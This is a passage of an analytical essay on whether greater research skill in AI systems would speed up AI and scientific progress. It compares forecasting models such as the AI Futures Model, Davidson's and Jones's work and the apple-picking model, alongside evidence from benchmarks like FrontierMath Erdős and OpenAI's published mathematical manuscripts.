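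Even a much larger survey of this kind could hardly settle the value of taste at 9 SD. Suppose that each SD adds 5 percent less to the logarithm of taste than the one before, and that taste at the 99.9th percentile stays at 3.7. The survey ratio would then be about 0.97, between the two reported values, and taste at 9 SD would be 27 instead of 45. If each SD added 3 percent more than the one before, the ratio would be 1.02 and taste at 9 SD would be 64. The respondents were also giving opinions about their field, and nobody checked these against what researchers at different percentiles had discovered.

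The same reader questioned how the model combines the taste of individual researchers. In the model, a company's taste is the average across its researchers, and AI systems replace anyone they outperform. The best researcher in a company of 1,000 people therefore accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the total, but in practice the best people often set the direction for everyone else. If they do, a company already gets much of the benefit of its best researcher's taste and would gain less from AI systems that matched that person.

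Measuring machines against the median researcher can overstate, possibly by a lot, how much they would add to a company that already employs excellent researchers. Estimates made for *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, show the difference. Replacing everyone at a real AI company with people as good as its best researcher would raise productivity 2.5-fold, while doing the same at an imaginary company staffed entirely by median researchers would raise it 6.25-fold. These figures imply that the real company is 2.5 times as productive as the imaginary one, whereas simple averaging in the newer model puts it only 9 percent ahead.

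### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

A system with better taste gets more from each experiment, so it finds better training methods sooner, and those methods produce a system with even better taste. The rate at which progress gets harder, β, works against this loop.

The model measures capability by effective compute, which is the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable system with present-day methods. If a new method halves the computing power that training requires, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let S be the efficiency of the training methods. If the number of chips and the rate of experiments stay fixed,

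growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

When m is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates through taste alone. The developers call this a taste-only singularity.

The median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, imply an m of 0.248 and a β of 0.315. With these values, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by 19 percent, but the next 19 percent improvement takes 24 percent more research effort. The gains in taste don't quite keep up with the rising effort, so each doubling of taste takes 20 percent longer than the last. However, Lifland is very unsure of the parameters, and m exceeds β in 38 percent of his simulations. This calculation ignores the upper limit on taste, which would slow progress somewhat.

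Progress continues even if the condition isn't met, because companies keep buying chips and automated coding lets them run experiments faster. In Lifland's median simulation, it takes about five years to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. His own estimate is closer to two years, partly because the model leaves out AI systems that design and manufacture better chips.

The value of m combines two estimates. The first is how many SDs an AI system climbs with each doubling of effective compute, which is about 0.4 at Lifland's values. The developers based this rate on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. The second is the gain in taste per SD, which evidence about human researchers can help estimate. The table keeps the rate of climb at 0.4 SD and compares the model's gain per SD with two of the slopes derived earlier from ρ, the correlation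 between ability and log output.

| Slope | Gain per SD | At 6 SD | At 9 SD | Gain per doubling of effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ = 0.2 | 1.3 times | 5 times | 10 times | 11% |
| AI Futures Model | 1.5 | 13 | 45 | 19% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 49 | 350 | 30% |

The loop sustains itself only if the last column is above 24 percent. That requires a gain in research taste of about 1.7 times per SD, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.41, or to a researcher at the 99.9th percentile having 5.3 times the median taste. Test scores support a ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, so on that evidence the loop would not sustain itself. But the tests miss much of research taste, and a system that improved by 0.6 SD per doubling instead of 0.4 would sustain the loop even with the model's own gain per SD.

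The developers' revisions show how finely balanced the result is. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected date of automated coding earlier but made only minor changes to what follows. Before its next update, the group saw early results from P-Zero Research, which has since published *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments. In response, Lifland raised the model's values for the taste of the best researchers, from 3.7 to 4, and for the rate at which AI systems gain taste, from 2.1 to 2.3.

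If nothing else changed, each doubling of effective compute would now improve taste by 22 percent, just below the threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also puts the best researchers at 4 but uses a rate of 3. Combined with Lifland's β, his values give 30 percent, enough for the loop to sustain itself. Brendan Halstead's values of 4.35 and 2.69 give 28 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree on how much the best human researchers exceed the median but differ on how fast machines climb the scale, and the heavy tail in human output contains no information about that speed.

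The update also lowered the estimated chance of very fast acceleration. The AI Futures Project's earlier model assumed that each new method improved AI systems immediately. A company must first train a system using the method, and the revised model includes that training time. All of the group's current forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government or company chooses to slow it down.

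Another reader's account of taste is less favourable to the loop. On this view, researchers learn taste from the results of experiments, their own or ones they read about, and it goes out of date as the field moves on to problems where old lessons no longer apply. Reading every textbook would give a machine one large gain, but further gains would depend on new experiments, so the computing power available for experiments would limit how much its taste could improve. How much this would slow the loop depends on how well lessons from one generation of AI systems carry over to the next.

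Other forecasters have been more cautious about acceleration in general. In a small pilot survey that METR (2025) describes, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

### Better researchers or more of them

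Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought instead treat superhuman researchers as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Economists have data on how progress responds to the number of researchers (a relationship summarised by λ), but nobody has data on minds better than any human's.

Davidson illustrates the method with researchers 1 SD more productive than average. He supposes that they are worth three times as many average researchers, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.37. He then assumes that each further SD also speeds up progress by 1.5 times. Researchers 5.7 SD above average would then make progress ten times as fast, which in the model is equivalent to having about 500 times as many average researchers.

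A critic objected that perhaps no number of ordinary people could do in a month what a much better mind could. Five hundred average mathematicians, for example, aren't obviously a substitute for one who sees how to prove a theorem. Davidson agreed, and he expects most of the gains to come from better thinking rather than more copies. He also calls it extremely unrealistic to assume that extra copies keep helping without limit. But he argues that the error from this assumption should roughly cancel the error from treating better thinking as extra copies, which is also unrealistic.

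With a constant λ, the two steps cancel exactly. If 1 SD of quality multiplies the pace of progress by q, the first step converts it into q^(1/λ) times as many researchers, and the second raises that number to the power λ, which gives q again. The forecast can therefore hold even if 500 real people couldn't match one genius, but it requires each SD to multiply the pace by the same q far beyond the human range. The reader of the AI Futures Model questioned this same assumption.

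Whether q stays the same depends partly on the distribution of idea quality. It stays the same in Kortum's power-law model, but not if the distribution has a thin exponential tail. In that case, a researcher whose ideas are on average twice as good as an ordinary researcher's is worth about 150 ordinary researchers when the best existing idea is 10 times as good as the ordinary average, and about 22,000 when it is 20 times as good. A conversion rate measured on today's problems would then be far too low for future ones.

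The critic also thought returns could be higher above the human range than within it, because a new kind of mind might find easy what every earlier mind had found nearly impossible. Davidson found this plausible and suggested looking for signs of it among people. If being ahead of everyone else brings a special advantage, the step from the tenth-best researcher to the best should be worth more than an equal step lower down, and he guessed that it would be. The AI Futures survey is weak evidence against this guess, since its respondents saw about the same gain per SD near the top as elsewhere.

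*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that adding more AI agents doesn't make up for a lack of taste. Populations of agents read earlier papers in four areas of AI research and proposed more than 90,000 new projects, which the benchmark compared with what human researchers later published in 2026. The agents covered much less of what the human community had chosen to do. Making the populations up to 17 times larger helped at first, but the results stopped improving well below the human level. This supports the critic, but the test is limited because a system with better taste than the human community would choose different projects and could also score badly.

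Davidson's own figures show how uncertain the value of researcher quality is. His median parameters imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes AI researchers' progress 4 times as fast. When he recalculated this multiplier from the *AI 2027* survey and another researcher's estimate of how much compute separates worse human experts from better ones, he first got 1.5. He raised it to 2.2 after a reader pointed out that he should compare the best researchers with a company made up entirely of median researchers rather than a real one.

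The corresponding figure in the AI Futures Model is 1.8 at Lifland's original values. With his β, the loop sustains itself only if the figure is at least 2.1, so 1.8 is too low, 2.2 is barely enough and 4 is more than enough. The 2.2 seemed too low to Davidson because, together with his other assumptions, it implied that an AI company would gain more from doubling the number of copies of a system it ran than from doubling the compute it used to train a better one, which seemed wrong to him.

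### Bottlenecks in research

Because the AI Futures Model multiplies taste by the rate of experiments, doubling taste doubles research effort however few experiments a company can run. Benjamin Jones's task model of the "marginal returns to intelligence" allows no such escape from the slowest parts of the work. If machines become k times as good at their tasks, progress becomes faster by a factor of

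(1 − s(1 − k^(−b)))^(−1/b)

where s is their share of research spending and b = θ/(θ − 1), as before. When k is infinite, this reduces to the limit given earlier, which is 2.25 for s = 1/3 and θ = −1.

Suppose machines choose and interpret a laboratory's experiments, work that takes a third of its spending, and they improve from the level of the median researcher to 6 SD above it. Depending on the slope, they become 5, 13 or 49 times as good. With θ at −1, the laboratory's progress becomes 1.5, 1.7 or 2.0 times as fast. The highest estimate of the machines' improvement is about ten times the lowest, but the resulting rate of progress is only about a third higher.

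The prediction depends heavily on θ, which measures how severely the weakest task holds back the rest. The AI Futures Model uses an exponent of the same kind, −0.155, to describe how well coding labour and computing power can replace each other. If θ had that value, infinitely good machines with a third of the spending would speed up research about 20-fold instead of 2.25-fold.

Jones has several reasons for a θ near −1. His work with Ahmadpoor on teams found a value of about −1 in the median field, although it varied the people in a team, not the machines. In computing, Amdahl's law gives the speed of a whole program as a weighted harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, which is equivalent to a θ of −1. He also appeals to experience. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists haven't come to understand the economy thousands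 of times faster. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed one step of drug design without greatly speeding up the whole process.

These examples are good evidence about narrow tools, but none of the tools chose what to study. A machine that made such choices better might change how much other work a project needs. A chemist who picks the right compound on the third attempt instead of the thirtieth saves 27 rounds of laboratory work. Jones's formula keeps the tasks fixed, so this saving would appear in it only as better performance at choosing.

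*TasteVal* measures this kind of saving directly. An AI system designs experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent, the same for every system, carries them out. The score depends on how much computing power the experiments use before the system matches the best human expert on that task. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best of the 20 systems, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better judgement can evidently replace some experiments in this kind of research.

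Such savings are limited in fields that depend on physical equipment. Jones calculates that if AI can do only half of the tasks that machines now perform, and the other half still require microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, infinitely intelligent AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.44. Researchers testing a cancer drug would also still have to wait for patients' tumours to respond.

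The limits are much looser if AI also takes over work that people do. With θ at −1, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of all human research tasks, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60 percent, machines must become about 100 times as productive on average to reach that acceleration, and if it takes over 80 percent, about 10 times. If AI can take over only a quarter of the tasks, research can accelerate at most fourfold. Jones therefore expects superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

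Even a modest acceleration in productivity growth makes a large difference over time. If productivity grows 1.8 percent a year, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years. If it grew 1.44 times as fast, at 2.6 percent a year, they would rise about 47-fold.

### A ceiling close to the best humans

Jones's machines can be infinitely intelligent, but François Chollet doubts that infinite intelligence is a meaningful idea. He thinks intelligence has an optimum and that smart humans are already approaching it. He has defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills, and efficiency can have a maximum.

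A simple search problem shows how this could apply to research. Suppose a scientist has 1,024 equally likely explanations for a result, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. The best experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, so even a superintelligence needs at least ten experiments on average to find the right one. A superintelligence could therefore be at most 20 percent faster than a scientist who needs 12.

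But this scientist starts with a complete list of explanations, and often the hard part of research is thinking of one that nobody has proposed, as Einstein did with general relativity. A limit on how efficiently a mind learns from each experiment also doesn't limit how many problems it can work on or how long a chain of reasoning it can follow.

If the best researchers were near an optimum, as Chollet's view implies, they should be nearly equal to one another, and each SD should matter less towards the top. But Olympiad scores still predict output among people with mathematics PhDs, and the AI Futures respondents saw no such flattening among AI researchers. Zener's curve for chemists did bend downwards near the top, but it was based on paper counts, and the most prolific chemist did not fit the pattern. Differences in persistence or resources could also keep researchers unequal even if differences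 in intelligence had stopped mattering, so the human record is only moderate evidence against his view.

The result for Opus 5.5 is another difficulty for his view, because no system can be 2.3 times as efficient as people who are close to the optimum. How serious the difficulty is depends on how skilled the experts were. *TasteVal* used 24 experts, with at least two on each task, and the better of two or three experts may be well below the best in the world. The confidence interval also extends down to 1.15, and if that were the true ratio, the experts could still be quite close to the optimum.

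Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to be a normal technology with gradual effects, argue that many tasks have a large irreducible error, meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that skilled humans are already near that limit. Election forecasting is one of their examples. If an election depends on events that haven't happened yet, a superintelligence can't predict it much better than a good human forecaster.

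Research has the same problem when someone must choose a project before knowing how it will turn out. In the earlier example, a scientist picks the best-looking of 100 ideas, and the scientist's impressions correlate at 0.5 with true quality. If each SD of quality makes an idea 2.7 times as valuable, the chosen idea is typically 3.5 times as valuable as the median one. A perfect judge would typically choose an idea worth 12 times the median. But if chance limits the best possible correlation to 0.7, no mind could typically choose an idea worth more than 5.8 times the median, which is only 1.7 times the value of the scientist's choice.

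Nobody knows where that limit lies. The large share of luck in single papers under the Q model doesn't reveal it, because someone who read the papers might have predicted part of that luck. Unlike an election forecaster, a laboratory can also reduce its uncertainty by running a cheap pilot study before committing to an expensive one. Irreducible error limits how well a researcher can rank the 100 ideas, but a better researcher could still start with better ideas.

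The economics writer Noah Smith argues that even if machines could never reason much better than clever people, they could become more capable in other ways. A machine could work faster, remember everything it had read, or run as many copies at once.

How much faster thinking helps again depends on the field. Suppose a biologist spends half of each project thinking and the other half waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast, but no better, would finish such a project in about half the time. It could finish a mathematician's project that involves no waiting for experiments in a hundredth of the time. Gains from speed, memory or extra copies don't require the relation between ability and output to continue past the best humans, so the heavy tail in human research can't be used to estimate their size.

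## What research by AI systems shows about greater skill

Companies release better AI systems every few months, and a tester can give an old system and a new one the same problem and the same budget. Nobody can do this with people, since a more able scientist usually also has better training, colleagues and equipment. If research output rises steeply with skill, the newer system should make much more progress on the same budget. The comparison is imperfect because a newer system often has more knowledge as well as better reasoning, but it is more direct than inferring the returns to skill from human careers.

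### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research problem to an apple tree. Each apple is a possible improvement, such as a change that makes an algorithm faster. People can find any apple, but slowly. An AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, searches faster and more cheaply but can reach only the low apples. "Low" means within the agent's reach, whether or not the improvement is easy for people to find.

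Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents look for, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can find. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second unchanged.

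Suppose the agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and searches ten times as fast as people for the same money. With spending measured in thousands of dollars, let the search rate be 0.01 for people (r_H) and 0.1 for the agent (r_A).

| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $13,500 | 22% | 13% |
| $27,000 | 28% | 24% |
| $50,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $100,000 | 30% | 63% |

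The agents start faster, but people overtake them at about $34,000. A sensible company would use agents until an extra dollar found just as much when spent on people, which happens when agent spending reaches

(1/r_A) × ln[h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) r_H)]

In this example that is $13,500. With the next $13,500, the company would find another 10 percent of the apples by spending it on people, or 6 percent by spending it on agents.

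Suppose that, after the first $13,500, the company gets a better agent that can reach half the tree but searches no faster. Spending $16,000 on it finds another 22 percent of the apples, while spending the same amount on the old agent would find 6 percent. In this example, greater skill is worth far more than a larger budget for the old agent, but the new agent also soon stops finding many more apples. People then continue the search, finding the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, a system with better taste gets more out of every experiment for as long as it works.

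The size of each jump depends on how many apples hang between the old agent's reach and the new one's, so the model is compatible with steep or flat returns to skill. Its basic version also assumes that people could eventually find every apple. Cunningham and Shetty extend it to agents that reach higher than people can, but nobody knows how many apples are beyond human reach, and the argument from exceptional scientists is about those apples.

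### Small improvements to AI training

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11 percent. Karpathy, who had not found these changes himself, called them real but not groundbreaking. They included adjustments to numerical settings and even to the random starting point.

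The agent's success here owed a lot to the number of attempts. Each trial took about five minutes, so 700 trials in sequence took almost two and a half days. Only 20 of the changes, or one in 35, were worth keeping. An agent with better judgement, which picked a useful change one time in ten, could have found 20 in about 17 hours. If each trial took a week, 700 trials would take more than 13 years, and judgement would matter much more.

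A public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible provides a longer history. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, four of which AI systems helped to set. Two of those four cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by merging two operations. The average record cut the time by about 4.4 percent. Muon, a training method that people developed during the contest, cut it by 21 percent, and companies have since used Muon to train much larger models.

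The comparison with the average record is unfair to the agents, because they started after people had already made many of the easy gains. Small gains can also be valuable. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google built, found a better way to schedule the company's computing jobs that recovered 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing power.

In their introduction, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that what agents could add to a well-studied optimisation problem in March 2026 was worth about one week of professional work. Later in the article they put it at around a month, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence. On either estimate, running the same agent twice would not double the gain, because the first run would already have found most of the improvements that the second could find.

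### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described the same stalling in mathematics. AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems Paul Erdős left behind, and about six hundred remained unsolved. Tao thought the next big advance in the models might help solve a few more.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on unsolved mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked the ones he found most difficult and interesting, and required that a solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each system got one attempt per problem,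 with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A score of two against zero could easily be luck, but Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup, which show how reliable its successes were.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
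| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while the other four systems failed at both. If each of those four had had even a 50 percent chance at each problem, all eight attempts would have failed only one time in 256, so the difference very probably reflects skill. Price may also explain part of it, because every system gets the same budget in the test and a more expensive system gets less computing for it.

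Extra money helped much less than extra skill. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or one per $10,000. All the attempts cost over $220,000 and produced five, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at most of the other problems, and none succeeded.

About 7 percent of Astra's attempts succeeded. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would happen about once in seven million times if every problem had the same 7 percent chance of being solved. Astra can evidently solve a few problems almost every time and most of them rarely or never, as the apple-picking model predicts. But a few failures don't prove that Astra can't solve a problem. If it had a one in twenty chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 86 percent of the time.

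The scores also understate how often these systems can find a proof, because writing it in Lean is a separate and sometimes enormous task. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

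By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had solved five of them in Epoch AI's own attempts. Many of the 17 solutions appeared in a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased model. They contain claims of progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That problem, which carries a $1 million prize, is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI described the model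 it used for Navier–Stokes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

The manuscripts are the best evidence so far that research output can rise steeply from one system to the next. Each success took a modest amount of computing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product OpenAI already sold. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. So a huge number of cooperating copies can't explain most of them.

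The number of problems tried could still explain part of the total. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which came to one group of results for every 11 problems. If each failure took as much computing as a success, each published group took nearer 32 hours than three when failures are included. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can tell how hard the 4,000 problems were or compare the model's success rate with Astra's on Bloom's list.

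Mathematicians have checked only part of the work. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had proofs in Lean. Sutherland, quoted in Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even if a quarter of the results without Lean proofs were wrong, about 85 percent of the total would still be correct.

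A Lean proof also guarantees less than it seems to. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof for one of its later claims, about the physical theory known as Yang–Mills, so outside mathematicians cannot judge it.

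Correct results can also be hard to use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A field gains less from a theorem if nobody understands its proof well enough to apply the method elsewhere. Counting the manuscripts therefore overstates their value, for the same reason that counting papers overstates the value of human scientists' work.

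The Navier–Stokes result is much weaker evidence about skill than the manuscripts are, because OpenAI used so much computing to get it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of work for one agent. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem estimated that the computing cost about $15 million. They also alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. To separate the model's skill from the size of the effort, OpenAI would have to give Astra the same number of agents and the same amount of time.

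### Who chose the questions

A new system's list of discoveries can exaggerate its lead over older systems if nobody had asked the older ones the same questions. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, using arguments generated by an early version of Astra. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two weaker systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved one of these results in an ordinary chat window. He concludes that the obstacle is often just asking the right question. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had tried without success.

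The Erdős test avoids this problem because every system faced the same 68 conjectures. But Bloom chose the conjectures, so the test doesn't measure research taste. A system may solve every problem it is given and still be poor at judging which problems are worth solving.

The October manuscripts may contain some evidence about taste. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself. These problems were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find good questions as well as answers, but it may have done so by proposing thousands and keeping the few that worked.

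Tests of taste in AI research give mixed results. In *TasteVal*, the best system designed better experiments than the human experts, but in *IdeaTaste*, the agents were well below the human level at proposing projects. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had also studied, and those researchers rejected the agents' papers. These results suggest that current systems are better at pursuing a well-defined goal than at deciding what would make a good paper, though the three tests used different tasks and systems.

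### Where skill can replace trial and error

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable subject for a more skilled system, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. In other fields, the value of greater skill depends on how well a researcher can predict a result before testing it.

Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* compares a problem's possible solutions to a landscape whose heights nobody knows in advance. If every height is an independent random draw, as in Kortum's model, a clever searcher can do no better than a dull one who keeps track of what they have tried. But if the landscape has a hidden structure, a searcher who works it out can predict the heights of distant points from a few observations.

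Suppose a chemist wants to find the best of 1,000 settings for a reaction. If the yields are random, the chemist must test all 1,000 to be certain of finding it. If instead the yield rises to a single peak and then falls, a chemist who realises this needs only 15 well-placed tests. Recognising the pattern saves the other tests, and no amount of intelligence could save them if the yields were random.

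Cunningham places genome mapping and selective plant breeding near the random end, and predicting how proteins fold near the structured end. Most fields probably contain both kinds of problem, so steep returns in mathematics would carry over to only some parts of biology. A field can also change type. Protein folding would have looked like a series of slow experiments until researchers had enough data and a good enough method to predict the shapes.

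### From better agents to faster progress

A gain on one task can far exceed the gain in overall progress. Anthropic reported that its models went from making a piece of training code run 3 times as fast to making it run 52 times as fast, but in September 2026 the company said it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

One explanation, from the apple-picking model, is that an agent can add less when people have already done more of the work. In the earlier example, agents costing $13,500 found 22 percent of the apples on an untouched tree, but they would find only another 3 percent if people had first spent $200,000 on that tree. A test that starts from simple code leaves many improvements for an agent to find, whereas engineers have usually spent years on the code that a company depends on.

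A second explanation is that jumps add up slowly. Suppose a company gets a better agent every four months, and each new agent makes a gain worth one month of a researcher's work. One researcher and the agent together do five months' work in four, so progress is 25 percent faster. If the gain is worth a week, progress is about 6 percent faster. Doubling the pace would take a gain worth four months. With ten researchers, a one-month gain speeds up progress by only 2.5 percent, and doubling the pace would take a gain worth 40 months.

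These figures leave out the help AI gives to researchers who stay in charge of the work, because Cunningham and Shetty deliberately exclude it from their model. The figures also depend on the gains staying the same size from one agent to the next. If agents improve the methods used to build their successors, each gain could be larger than the last, and progress could accelerate without human help. In the model, this acceleration requires many undiscovered improvements just beyond the current agents' reach.

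The jumps may also be hard to see in a company's overall progress. New models come out often, companies keep improving the software around them, and every human discovery can put new problems within an agent's reach. A smooth trend therefore can't show whether agents are making a difference. A company could find out by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with the newest agents or teams with the previous ones, and giving both the same computing power.
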